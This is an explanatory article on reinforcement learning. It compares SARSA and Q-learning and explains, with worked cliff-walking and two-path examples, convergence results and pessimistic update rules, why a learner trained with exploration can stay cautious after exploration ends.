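# On-policy and off-policy learning, and why a cautious learner can stay cautious after exploration stops

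## What a value estimate assumes about later behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. Nobody tells it which action would have been right, so it has to work out from the rewards alone which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Many methods do this by estimating, for each action in each situation, the total reward that will follow. On-policy and off-policy learning make this estimate using different assumptions about how the learner will behave after the action. The assumption can lead a learner to avoid an action that it could carry out perfectly well.

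### Rewards, policies and values

The learner's situation is called its state, s. In each state it takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. In chess, the state would be the position on the board, the actions would be the legal moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The learner adds up r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count.

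A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The rule can be a poor one or a random one, such as choosing by coin toss. The value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy from then on. Q(s,a) is the learner's estimate of that value for action a in state s.

The value of an action depends on the policy the agent follows from then on. Suppose a robot arm can pick up a glass, which earns no reward. On the next step it can either place the glass on a shelf, for a reward of 10, or drop it, for a reward of −10, and then the task ends. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, picking up the glass is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the arm will certainly place it on the shelf, and −9 if the arm will certainly drop it. If the arm will choose between the two by tossing a coin, picking up the glass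 is worth 0. Only the policy for the next step differs between these cases, so picking up the glass has no definite value until that policy is specified.

### Why learners explore

A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate follows the greedy policy. This is sensible once the estimates are right, but it is a poor way to learn them. Suppose a good action goes badly the first time, and its estimate falls below those of the other actions. The learner then stops choosing it and gets no new experience that could correct the estimate. Learners therefore explore by sometimes taking actions that look inferior to find out whether they are.

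The simplest method is ε-greedy choice. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the learner picks at random among all the available actions; otherwise it takes the one it rates best. The random pick can also land on the best-rated action, so with k actions that action has a total probability of 1 − ε + ε/k. For ten actions and ε = 0.1, this is 91%. The method is crude because the random pick doesn't depend on how bad an action looks, so letting go of the glass is as likely to be picked as any other action.

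The learner has to estimate what its actions are worth if it acts well afterwards, but to do this it must sometimes act badly. If the robot arm has two actions to choose from and an exploration rate of 0.2, it places the glass 90% of the time and drops it 10% of the time, for an average reward of 8. Picking the glass up is then worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 if the arm goes on exploring, and 9 if it stops. Both values are correct, and which one the learner should store depends on the later behaviour the estimate assumes.

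### Two update rules and the term that differs

One way to estimate a value is to complete the task many times and average the total reward. Temporal-difference learning instead updates the estimate after each step, without waiting for the task to end. The learner adds the reward it just received to its discounted estimate of what comes next, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Similarly, a chess player who sees a position turn bad can think less of the move that led there before the game is over. Building one estimate on another is called bootstrapping, and it means that any assumption built into the later estimates spreads back to the earlier ones, step by step.

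The two standard algorithms are SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan proposed in 1994, and Q-learning, which Watkins had introduced five years before. SARSA owes its name to the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. Its update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

and the update in Q-learning is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

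Here α is the step size, which sets how far each update moves the estimate, and a′ is the action the learner takes next. The two rules differ only in the estimate that follows γ. SARSA uses the estimate for the next action taken. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among all the actions b available in the new state, whether or not the learner takes that action. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, traces the distinction to this term, since only the SARSA update depends on which action the learner takes next. He also points out that the two rules agree when the learner takes its best-rated action, so they differ only on exploratory steps.

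Suppose the robot arm already has the right estimates for placing the glass (10) and dropping it (−10), has an estimate of 0 for picking it up, and uses a step size of 0.1. It picks up the glass, then lets go because of a random exploratory choice. SARSA moves the estimate for picking up towards 0.9 × (−10), so it falls to −0.9. Q-learning moves it towards 0.9 × 10, so it rises to 0.9 even though the arm dropped the glass. Over many attempts, with a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate, the SARSA estimate settles at 7.2 and the Q-learning estimate at 9.

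In a larger problem, the gap can change which action looks best. *Learning to Act*, a chapter of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, gives the values the two algorithms reach in a small world where going up from the starting state leads to a place in which random moves are very dangerous.

| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 |
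| SARSA, ε = 0.1 | 13.04 | 13.95 |
| SARSA, ε = 0.2 | 9.27 | 7.90 |

Going up is the better action for a learner that never explores. It is still barely better for one that explores 10% of the time, but at 20% it becomes the worse of the two. Only the learner's rate of random action differs between the last two rows, and the Q-learning values do not depend on that rate. The chapter gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where the best route may pass close to the edge and a single random step may be disastrous. SARSA finds a policy that keeps the robot away from the edge. The best-known teaching example, with a short, risky path along a cliff and a long, safe one, works the same way.

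SARSA's value of 7.90 in the table is accurate for a learner that will keep taking random actions a fifth of the time, so it is not an underestimate. *Learning to Act* therefore recommends SARSA for an agent that explores while deployed, and suggests Q-learning for one that learns beforehand and will not explore once deployed. Problems arise when someone uses values that are accurate for one of these agents to control the other.

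A third algorithm, Expected SARSA, makes the role of the assumed future clearer. It replaces the value of the single next action with the average value of all possible next actions, weighted by how likely a policy is to take each one. If that policy is the learner's own ε-greedy policy, the robot arm's target is 7.2 every time instead of jumping between 9 and −9. If it is the greedy policy, the algorithm is exactly Q-learning. Expected SARSA can therefore be on-policy or off-policy, depending on whether the learner follows the policy used in the average.

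### Whose experience, and whose future

A value estimate raises two questions that people often confuse: which policy produced the experience, and which policy's future behaviour the estimate is about. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the first the behaviour policy and the second the target policy. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same, exploration included, and off-policy when they differ. As Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*: "Off-policy means only that the data-generating and target rules differ." The definition doesn't require a second person or machine.

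Crossing the two questions gives four combinations.

| Who produced the experience | Whose future behaviour the estimate values | Example | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner | The learner's own, exploration included | SARSA | On-policy |
| The learner | The greedy policy's | Q-learning while exploring | Off-policy |
| A human operator | The operator's own | Estimating how much the operator's way of working earns | On-policy |
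| A human operator | The greedy policy's | Q-learning on a log of the operator's work | Off-policy |

Q-learning is off-policy even when the learner uses only its own experience, because it behaves ε-greedily but estimates the value of the greedy policy. Off-policy learning therefore includes more than learning from others. It covers any learner that estimates the value of a policy other than the one that produced its data. This includes a learner that reuses its own old experience, since its estimates, and therefore its policy, have changed in the meantime.

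Running the SARSA update along the operator's log, with the operator's next action as a′, estimates the value of the operator's own policy, including any mistakes. The target and behaviour policies are the same, even though the learner contributed nothing to the data. Plaat writes that a database of stored experience, such as medical records, leaves room only for off-policy methods. That is true when the goal is to find a better policy than the one in the records, but estimating how well the recorded doctors did requires no second policy.

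For understanding caution, the distinction has to depend on whose future the value estimate describes, and some common descriptions blur this. Tulane University's *Model-Free Control*, a set of lecture slides adapted from a course by the researcher David Silver, sums up on-policy learning as "Learn on the job" and off-policy learning as "Look over someone's shoulder". The second slogan fits the Q-learner with the operator's log, but it fits the solitary Q-learner only if "someone" can be the learner itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) distinguishes methods by how they collect and reuse data. On-policy methods need fresh data from the current policy, while off-policy methods can draw on past experience. This does little harm for its example, REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly from the results of its own runs, because older data do come from a different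 policy. But a Q-learner that updates after every step and then discards the step uses only fresh data from its current policy, so it would count as on-policy by this test, even though it values a policy that it does not follow.

Off-policy learning is attractive because the target policy can be chosen freely. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the data can come from sources such as human demonstrators and conventional controllers, and a learner can study several policies at once or learn the optimal one while it continues to explore. The textbook also warns that off-policy methods are typically more complex, can be less stable and may converge more slowly in practice.

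Whatever its target, off-policy learning is also limited by coverage, which is how far the data include the states and actions whose values the learner needs. A learner can value a policy other than the one that produced its data only if the data include the actions that the other policy would take. According to *Learning to Act*, an off-policy learner can find the best policy even while acting entirely at random, as long as it explores enough. Random behaviour performs badly, but given enough time it tries everything. If a skilled operator never goes near the stairs, a learner can't find out from the operator's log what happens there.

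### Where low estimates come from

In what follows, a conservative estimate is one that is lower than what the action would bring if the learner acted well afterwards. The learner's own random actions can produce one, as with the 7.2 for picking up the glass. So can built-in pessimism, which is a penalty or worst-case assumption in the learning rule that lowers the estimate regardless of the data. The third source is poor coverage, where the learner has too little evidence to correct a low estimate because it has tried the action too few times or is learning from fixed recordings in which the action rarely occurs. All three make the learner avoid the action, so its behaviour doesn't show which one is responsible.

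## Cliff walking: a learner that counts its own mistakes

In the cliff-walking example, the learner moves one square at a time on a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Every ordinary move brings a reward of −1, so a shorter route is better. A step onto the cliff brings −100 and sends the learner back to the start to try again. Later rewards count as much as immediate ones (γ = 1).

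The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, for a total reward of −13. The route along the top row takes 17. A learner that never makes a random move should walk along the edge. With an exploration rate of 0.1, Q-learning learns the edge route, while SARSA learns the longer one through the upper part of the grid.

SARSA does better during training, settling at about −25 per attempt, compared with about −50 for Q-learning. The edge route has eleven squares, including the start, where one of the four possible moves leads over the cliff. The learner makes that move with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025 on each of these squares, so it falls on about a quarter of its crossings (1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.24). The Q-learner's estimate for the route is still −13 because it leaves out these random moves.

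The pattern doesn't depend on these exact numbers. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) ran both algorithms on a ten-square-wide version with an exploration rate of 0.3. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 50, and a fall ended the attempt. The Q-learner's preferred moves ran right above the cliff, while the SARSA learner's stayed well away from it.

Exploration can also change which action is best in a problem without a cliff. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with three states, two actions, *l* and *r*, and a discount factor of 0.9. Without exploration, the best action in state *y* is *r*, which is worth 75.8 against 74.9 for *l*. (The published text misprints both actions as *r*.) If half of all actions are exploratory, *l* becomes the better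 choice, at 58.8 against 58.6. Exploration lowers the value of *r* more than that of *l* because a learner that chooses *r* in *y* will sometimes go on to take a bad action in another state, *z*.

### The two-path example

We can follow every number by hand in a smaller problem. At the start, the learner chooses between two actions, Detour and Ledge. Detour gives a reward of −4 and ends the attempt. Ledge gives −1 and takes the learner onto a ledge, where it chooses between Forward, which gives −1, and Step-off, which gives −100. Both end the attempt. Rewards are not discounted. If the learner always chooses Forward on the ledge, the ledge path gives a total of −2, so Ledge is better than Detour by 2.

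Now let the learner explore with ε = 0.1. Half of its random picks on the ledge land on Step-off, so it steps off 5% of the time and goes Forward 95% of the time. Being on the ledge is then worth 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−100) = −5.95, and choosing Ledge at the start is worth one less, −6.95. SARSA's estimate settles there. For any exploration rate, the value is

$$Q(\text{start},\text{Ledge}) = -1 - \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\times 1 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\times 100 = -2 - 49.5\,\varepsilon$$

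Detour is worth −4 at every exploration rate, so the two paths are equally good when 49.5ε = 2, at ε ≈ 0.04. SARSA learns to take Ledge below that rate and Detour above it. Q-learning gives Ledge a value of −2 at every rate.

| | SARSA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Ledge, ε = 0.1 | −6.95 | −2 |
| Value of Detour | −4 | −4 |
| Preferred path | Detour | Ledge |
| Average reward per attempt while exploring | −4.15 | −6.80 |
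| Average reward per attempt if it stops exploring and keeps its preference | −4 | −2 |

The averages during exploration include random picks at the start and on the ledge. SARSA is ahead by 2.65 per attempt during training and behind by 2 afterwards. Its estimate of −6.95 for Ledge becomes conservative only when the random actions stop, because Ledge would then bring −2.

### Three ways to end exploration

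Suppose the SARSA learner has settled on its values at ε = 0.1 and its operator then sets ε to 0. The learner's later behavior depends on whether it keeps learning and whether it still tries Ledge.

If the operator also switches learning off, the learner keeps taking Detour on every attempt and earns 2 less each time than it could. Trained systems are commonly used this way. Jensen notes that researchers frequently train Q-learners with random exploration and then evaluate them without it. This is harmless for Q-learning, but a SARSA learner trained this way stays cautious when it is used.

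Even if learning stays on, the estimate for Ledge doesn't correct itself once the cause of the falls has gone. The learner rates Detour at −4 and Ledge at −6.95, so it takes Detour and updates only the estimate for Detour, which was already right. Switching to the Q-learning rule at this point makes no difference, because neither rule updates the value of an action that the learner doesn't take. The learner will try Ledge again only if its estimate for Detour drops below −6.95, for example because the return from Detour changes to −8.

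The error is permanent unless the learner is forced to visit the ledge again, but a few visits would be enough to correct it. The learner's estimates on the ledge are correct, at −1 for Forward and −100 for Step-off, so a greedy learner there would go Forward, and each visit would pull the estimate for Ledge towards −2. With a step size of 0.1, nine forced visits would raise that estimate from −6.95 to −3.92, above Detour. The learner would then choose Ledge on its own and complete the correction.

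The third way is to lower ε gradually while the learner keeps learning. Suppose the operator first lowers it to 0.02, where the value of Ledge is −2.99, which is better than Detour. The learner still prefers Detour at first, but it picks Ledge at random on 1% of its attempts, and on average each visit raises its estimate of Ledge. With the same step size, about 13 visits bring the average estimate above −4, which takes around 1,300 attempts. After that the learner prefers Ledge, and the estimate rises to −2 as ε falls to 0. Individual runs vary a lot, since one step off the ledge can undo many good visits.

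Only the gradual ending removes the caution, because with the other endings the learner never tries Ledge again after the danger has fallen.

### The convergence theorem

Singh and colleagues proved that gradually reducing exploration works in general. They call a way of choosing actions "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE, if the learner tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its choices become greedy in the limit. If a SARSA learner's choices are GLIE, its estimates converge with probability 1 to the values of the best possible policy, and its behaviour converges to that policy.

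The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, a way for the learner to get from any state to any other, a discount factor below 1, and rewards with finite variance. The learner has to keep a separate number for each action in each state, so the theorem doesn't cover a neural network that estimates many values at once. The step sizes for each action must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets this condition. The steps add up to enough to overcome any initial error, and they shrink fast enough for random variation to average out. The two-path example has no discounting, but every attempt ends within two steps, so the same reasoning applies.

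The proof treats SARSA as Q-learning with an error. SARSA's target is the Q-learning target plus the term

$$\gamma\,\big[\,Q(s',a') - \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

which is zero when the learner takes its best-rated next action and negative or zero otherwise. On the ledge, the term is 0 for Forward and −99 for Step-off. At ε = 0.1 it averages −4.95, exactly the gap between −6.95 and −2. As exploration fades, the average shrinks to zero, provided that the estimates themselves stay within bounds. Singh and colleagues show that they do by placing them between those of two other learners, one that always assumes the best next action and one that always assumes the worst. What remains in the limit is ordinary Q-learning, which earlier work had already shown to converge.

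The proof also shows why an abrupt stop fails. Setting ε to 0 makes the learner greedy at once, which satisfies half of the definition, but the learner then takes Ledge only a finite number of times in total. The step sizes for Ledge no longer add up to infinity, and no further updates reduce the error of −4.95.

Exploration that fades too quickly has the same effect. If ε is 1/n² on the learner's nth visit to a state, the learner picks Ledge at random less than once on average, however long it runs. Singh and colleagues show that ε = c/n fades slowly enough for the theorem, for any c between 0 and 1, but this rate can still be impractical. With c close to 1, a learner that prefers Detour picks Ledge at random about seven times in its first million attempts. The exploration rate on the ledge depends on the number of visits there, and it takes about 25 visits to fall below 0.04, the level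 at which Ledge becomes worthwhile. A rate of 1/√n also meets both conditions and gives about 1,000 random picks of Ledge in a million attempts. The theorem guarantees that caution will eventually disappear, but it doesn't limit how long that takes.

Its conditions aren't always necessary, either. Singh and colleagues point to several successful systems that learned with no deliberate exploration, including the strongest backgammon program of the time and an elevator controller. In Jensen's cliff world, a Q-learner with ε = 0 also found the best route. But in another grid, with one goal worth 20 and another worth 50, some exploration made the learner more likely to find the better goal. A greedy learner gets stuck if its early estimates happen to lead it away from the best action. A few unlucky tries can cause this even when no further steps follow the action.

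### If exploration never stops

Some learners have to keep exploring because the world may change and they need to notice. Singh and colleagues studied learners that do this by choosing actions with fixed probabilities according to rank, such as 95% for the better-rated of two actions and 5% for the other. Choosing ε-greedily with a constant ε is one example. They proved that SARSA then converges to the best policy available to a learner that has to choose this way.

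In the two-path example with ε fixed at 0.1, that policy ranks Detour above Ledge, so SARSA's caution is justified as long as exploration continues.

This second result requires step sizes that shrink to zero, so the learner keeps losing reward to exploration long after it can no longer learn anything from it. Singh and colleagues call this "somewhat self-contradictory". A learner with a constant step size avoids this problem, but its estimates never settle. At a step size of 0.1, a single step off the ledge takes the estimate for Ledge from −6.95 to about −16.4. If exploration ends abruptly just after such a fall, the estimate stays at about −16.4.

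### Caution that fades on a schedule

The learner's caution and its exploration rate don't have to move together. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced an off-policy algorithm, G-learning, that is cautious early on and becomes less so as it gathers data, even if ε stays the same. Their aim was to stop Q-learning from trusting its first, noisy estimates too much. G-learning does this by penalising any policy that departs from random choice, and it relaxes the penalty over time. In terms of rewards, it replaces the best next estimate in the Q-learning update with

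$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_b \rho(b)\, e^{\kappa Q(s',b)}$$

where ρ(b) is the probability of action b under random choice and κ grows steadily during training. When κ is close to 0, the expression is the plain average over all next actions. When κ is very large, it is the best next estimate, and the algorithm becomes Q-learning.

On the ledge, the expression starts near −50.5, the average of −1 and −100, and rises towards −1. Ledge overtakes Detour when κ reaches about 0.35. Until then, the learner behaves as if it might step off, but not because of its actual exploration rate.

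Fox and colleagues tested the algorithm on a cliff-walking grid where a fall gives a reward of −5, with ε fixed at 0.1. Early on, it avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA, and it reached the correct values for a learner without exploration faster than either Expected SARSA or Q-learning. This shows that a learner can have SARSA's safety early in training without keeping SARSA's values. The learner still has to visit the edge after the penalty has faded, and here the fixed exploration rate ensured that it did. If exploration had ended while the penalty was strong, the learner would have stayed away from the edge and never corrected its low estimates. A pessimistic rule that always gave 5% of the weight to the worst next action would keep Ledge's value at −6.95 no matter how often the learner returned.

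### Recomputing values from stored experience

A learner that has stopped exploring may still have a record of what happened while it explored. After 1,000 attempts at ε = 0.1 with a preference for Detour, the SARSA learner has been on the ledge about 50 times and has stepped off two or three times. Suppose it has stored each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It can then run the Q-learning update over the old steps:

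1. The steps that begin on the ledge give Forward a value of −1 and Step-off a value of −100.
2. The steps that begin with Ledge have a reward of −1 and lead to the ledge, where the best action is worth −1.
3. The value of Ledge is therefore −1 + (−1) = −2.

The learner now prefers Ledge, even though it hasn't taken any new actions. The falls are still in the record, but they count only against Step-off, the action that caused them.

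Learning algorithms routinely reuse old experience. Jensen describes Dyna, an algorithm that makes extra value updates between real actions, using either a learned model of the world or a memory of past steps. The deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, draws old steps at random from a store and updates towards the best-rated next action. Caution depends on the update rule. If the learner went through the same record with the SARSA rule, which uses the next actions it had actually taken, it would again arrive at about −6.95.

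The record also needs more detail than the total for each attempt. With only totals, the learner's ledge attempts would appear as a series of −2s with an occasional −101, and it couldn't tell whether a −101 came from its own random pick or from bad luck. The record must also cover the right actions, which here means at least one Forward, but it doesn't have to include a complete success. On the cliff-walking grid, even if the learner has never crossed the whole edge without falling, Q-learning can join the first half of one attempt to the second half of another, because each update uses only one step of an attempt. The correction would fail to reach the start only if the record had a gap, such as an edge square that the learner never left in the right direction.

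### Training with noise and deploying without it

The same problem arises in robotics and other control tasks, where an action is often a continuous quantity such as the force of a motor. Learners in these tasks commonly explore by adding random noise to every action, and engineers commonly switch the noise off when they put the system to use. Many of these systems use policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the average reward. Since the learner collects that reward with the noise on, training optimizes the policy to work with noise.

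Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, worked out how much this can cost. Let σ be the size of the noise and d the number of quantities that make up an action. Let L be a limit on how much the total reward can change per unit of change in the actions. Switching the noise off changes a given policy's reward by at most L√d σ. If training finds the best policy with noise, the loss from deploying it without noise, compared with the best noise-free policy, is at most

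$$2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

The factor of 2 appears because the noise can make the best noise-free policy look worse than it is by up to L√d σ, and the chosen policy look better than it is by up to the same amount. Montenegro and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss is at least 0.28L√d σ, so no general argument can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

The bound is reassuring for smooth problems, where a slightly different action has a slightly different result. At the edge of a cliff, however, a tiny change in steering can raise the penalty from 1 to 100, so L is enormous and the bound is too loose to tell us much. The two-path example has a similar jump with discrete choices. The loss from deploying SARSA's preference without exploration is zero for any exploration rate below 0.04 during training, and jumps to 2 just above it. The bound is therefore least useful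 where small errors have large consequences, which is also where a noisy learner has most reason to be cautious.

A learner needs noise to find good policies, so less noise isn't always better. Montenegro and colleagues trained controllers for three simulated bodies, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner, with noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The difference between performance with and without noise grew with the noise level, as the theory predicts. But controllers trained with intermediate noise levels performed best once the noise was removed. When the noise was in the actions, the best variance was 1 for the swimmer and 10 for the other two. The experiments measured total reward, so they don't show how much of the difference came from excess caution.

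One way round the trade-off is to start with a lot of noise and reduce it, which is the continuous counterpart of lowering ε gradually. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, analysed a method that trains in phases and lowers the noise between phases on a fixed schedule. Under certain assumptions about the shape of the problem, it converges to the best noise-free policy. Getting within δ of that policy takes on the order of 1/δ⁵ trial runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The common practice of letting the learner adjust its own noise level along with its policy needs only about 1/δ³ runs, but their guarantee for it reaches only the best noisy policy, so the slower guarantee is the relevant one for anyone who plans to switch the noise off.

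Explicit safety limits raise a further difficulty. Suppose the two-path learner may fall on at most 1% of its attempts. At ε = 0.1, a learner that prefers Ledge falls on nearly 5% of them, so the limit rules out that preference during training, even though the same learner would never fall once exploration stopped. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extended the noise-off approach to problems with limits on average costs, such as the rate of falls. They proved that training with noise and switching it off at the end can converge to the best noise-free policy that respects the limits. The proof again requires rewards and costs to change smoothly with the policy, so it doesn't show what happens at a cliff.

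### When the safe path is the right one to keep

Some SARSA learners should stay cautious after training ends. The value of −2 for Ledge assumes that the learner always goes Forward, but a deployed machine may slip for reasons unrelated to exploration, such as imprecise motors or sensors that misread its position. If it steps off with probability p, Ledge is worth −2 − 99p, so Detour is better whenever p is above about 2%. An engineer who has measured a slip rate of 3% should keep the safe path, even with ε at 0.

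The threshold also depends on how bad a fall is. If the penalty for stepping off were 10,000 instead of 100, a slip rate of 0.02% would be enough to make Detour better, and a rate that low would be hard to rule out from a few hundred training attempts. When a fall would destroy the machine or injure someone, it may be reasonable to accept a loss of 2 per attempt to avoid relying on an estimate of the slip rate. The case for Ledge is strongest when falls are tolerable and the operator has good evidence that the falls in training came from the learner's random picks.

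The stored record can often provide that evidence. Suppose the learner had chosen Forward every time and gusts of wind had blown it over the edge 5% of the time. The totals would be the same as before, −2 on most attempts and −101 on a few. But the falls would now lower Forward's value to −5.95. Recomputing Ledge's value with the best next action would give −6.95, so Q-learning would choose Detour too.

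## Expecting to act badly later: β-pessimistic learning and anxious avoidance

A learner can rate Ledge too low even if it never acts at random and no wind ever blows it over the edge. This can happen when its update rule values states as if the learner will sometimes take its worst available action. Chris Gaskett proposed such a rule, β-pessimistic Q-learning, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond its Control* (2003). Psychologists have since used it to model anxiety, in which people avoid situations they could handle.

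### Mixing the best and the worst next action

Q-learning values an action as if the learner will act as well as it can from then on, but the learner may not always stay in control. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who may take over in the next state and choose the most damaging action. A failed component could have a similar effect. In such cases, the value of the next state depends on who or what will be in control there.

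Gaskett's rule allows for this by averaging the best and the worst next estimates:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,\big(w \max_b Q(s',b) + (1-w)\min_b Q(s',b)\big) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The pessimism weight, w, applies to the best next action, so a lower w makes the learner more pessimistic. At w = 1 the rule is Q-learning, and at w = 0 the learner assumes it will take the worst action at every later step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes Gaskett's β as the weight on the worst action, so w = 1 − β. Klima and colleagues use the same mixture but interpret the weight on the worst action as the probability of an attack.

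Gaskett was looking for a compromise between Q-learning and an older method, Heger's Q̂-learning, which keeps the lowest target it has ever computed:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_b \hat Q(s',b)\big)$$

These estimates can fall but never rise. In the two-path example, Q̂-learning still values Ledge at −2 if its estimates start at 0, because it calculates that value as if the learner will choose Forward. But if a gust blows the learner off the ledge once after it has chosen Forward, the estimate for Forward drops permanently to −100. The next time the learner takes Ledge, the estimate for Ledge drops permanently to −101.

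García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a cliff world with some randomness, where the learner always took its best-rated action. He found Q̂-learning so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. His own rule with β = 0.5 was about as pessimistic, although the learner sometimes reached the goal, which it never did with Q̂-learning. A β of 0.5 puts a very large weight on the worst action, and in the two-path example a much smaller weight is enough to change the learner's behaviour.

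### The ledge under a pessimistic rule

On the ledge, the best action is Forward, worth −1, and the worst is Step-off, worth −100. The value of Ledge at the start is therefore

$$Q(\text{start},\text{Ledge}) = -1 + w\times(-1) + (1-w)\times(-100) = -101 + 99w$$

Detour is worth −4 whatever w is, because the attempt ends there, with no later action to be pessimistic about. Ledge is better only if w is above 97/99 (about 0.98).

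| w | Value of Ledge | Preferred path | Actual reward per attempt without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | Ledge | −2 |
| 0.98 | −3.98 | Ledge | −2 |
| 0.95 | −6.95 | Detour | −4 |
| 0.5 | −51.5 | Detour | −4 |
| 0 | −101 | Detour | −4 |

At w = 0.95, Ledge is worth −6.95, the same as for the SARSA learner with ε = 0.1. The values match because, with two actions, an exploration rate of 0.1 also puts a weight of 0.05 on the worst action. With more actions, the weights differ, because exploration divides ε among all the actions while the pessimistic rule puts all of 1 − w on the worst one. On the cliff-walking grid, which has four actions, a fall from each edge square gets four times as much weight with w = 0.9 as with ε = 0.1.

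Lowering ε gradually let the SARSA learner recover, because its visits to the ledge went better and better, but it doesn't help the pessimistic learner. Each time that learner takes Ledge, it updates towards −1 + 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−100) = −6.95, whatever it does next on the ledge. The estimate would still be −6.95 after a thousand safe crossings, and replaying stored steps with the same rule wouldn't change it.

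Experience of the danger can even make the learner more cautious. Suppose the learner has the right value for Forward but has stepped off only a few times, so its estimate for Step-off is still moving from 0 toward −100. Ledge looks worse than Detour only once that estimate drops below −41, which happens on the sixth fall if the step size is 0.1. Before then, the learner would take Ledge, the better path.

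Klima and colleagues proved that, for any fixed w, the estimates converge to these pessimistic values, given the usual conditions on step sizes and rewards. The proof uses the fact that taking the maximum, the minimum or a weighted average of the two cannot widen the largest gap between two sets of estimates. Discounting then narrows the gap with each round of updates, so the estimates converge to the same values wherever they start.

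They also proved that the ordinary Q-learning values return if the weight on the worst action shrinks to zero. The pessimistic target differs from the Q-learning target by

$$\gamma\,(1-w)\,\big[\min_b Q(s',b) - \max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

which on the ledge is 0.05 × (−99) = −4.95. SARSA has the same average error at ε = 0.1, and the two proofs treat it in much the same way. But SARSA's error shrinks as exploration fades, and this one shrinks only if something changes w. A learner with w fixed at 0.95 is in full control of its actions and gives up 2 per attempt for as long as it runs.

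### When the pessimism is accurate

If an attacker really took over on 5% of visits to the ledge, −6.95 would be the correct value and the learner would be right to take Detour. Klima and colleagues tested the rule in similar conditions on the cliff-walking grid, with ε = 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 on the worst action. In one version every chosen action went through, in another a random action replaced it 10% of the time, and in a third an attacker chose the worst action 10% of the time. Over the first 100 attempts the pessimistic learners did better than the standard ones, especially under attack. Over 100,000 attempts they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

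In the version without disturbances, the learner still made random moves of its own, so this version doesn't quite test a learner in full control. Pessimism about later actions helps there for the same reason SARSA's caution does.

In a second set of tests, the learners trained without attacks and then faced them at rates between 0.1% and 20%, with the weight on the worst action set to match. On the cliff grid, the pessimistic learners were sometimes no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA, which Klima and colleagues attributed to the small number of alternative routes. The pessimistic learners had more of an advantage on a grid with puddles, where two learners jointly steered one robot and could choose among several routes of different safety. They also beat the standard learners in most cases when the weight was fixed at 0.1 and the true attack rate was somewhat higher or lower. But all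 the true rates in that test were fairly high, so it doesn't show how much the rule reduces performance when a learner's control never fails.

A learner could avoid that drawback by estimating w from experience. *Balanced Q-learning* (2021) describes an algorithm that also combines the best and worst next estimates, but adjusts the weight during learning to estimate how much optimism suits the environment.

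The two-path learner could do something simpler and count how often its actions go as intended. Suppose it treats w = 0.95 as if it had already seen 100 choices, 5 of which went wrong. After another 148 choices without an error, the error rate would be 5/248, and w would be just above the threshold for preferring Ledge. If the learner assumed the same error rate everywhere, it could collect this evidence without going near the ledge, since every time it chose Detour and got Detour would count. If it assumed that its control fails only in dangerous places, however, it would learn nothing about the ledge from choosing Detour.

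### A model of anxious avoidance

People with anxiety disorders often avoid situations long before any threat appears, and they keep doing so even when nothing bad happens. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) suggest in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* that anxious people's false beliefs about how they will act later could explain this. Cars endanger pedestrians, but a pedestrian who will obey the traffic signals gains little safety by staying indoors. Being able to avoid a danger later should make it less threatening now, but someone who expects to fail to avoid it has reason to stay away much earlier.

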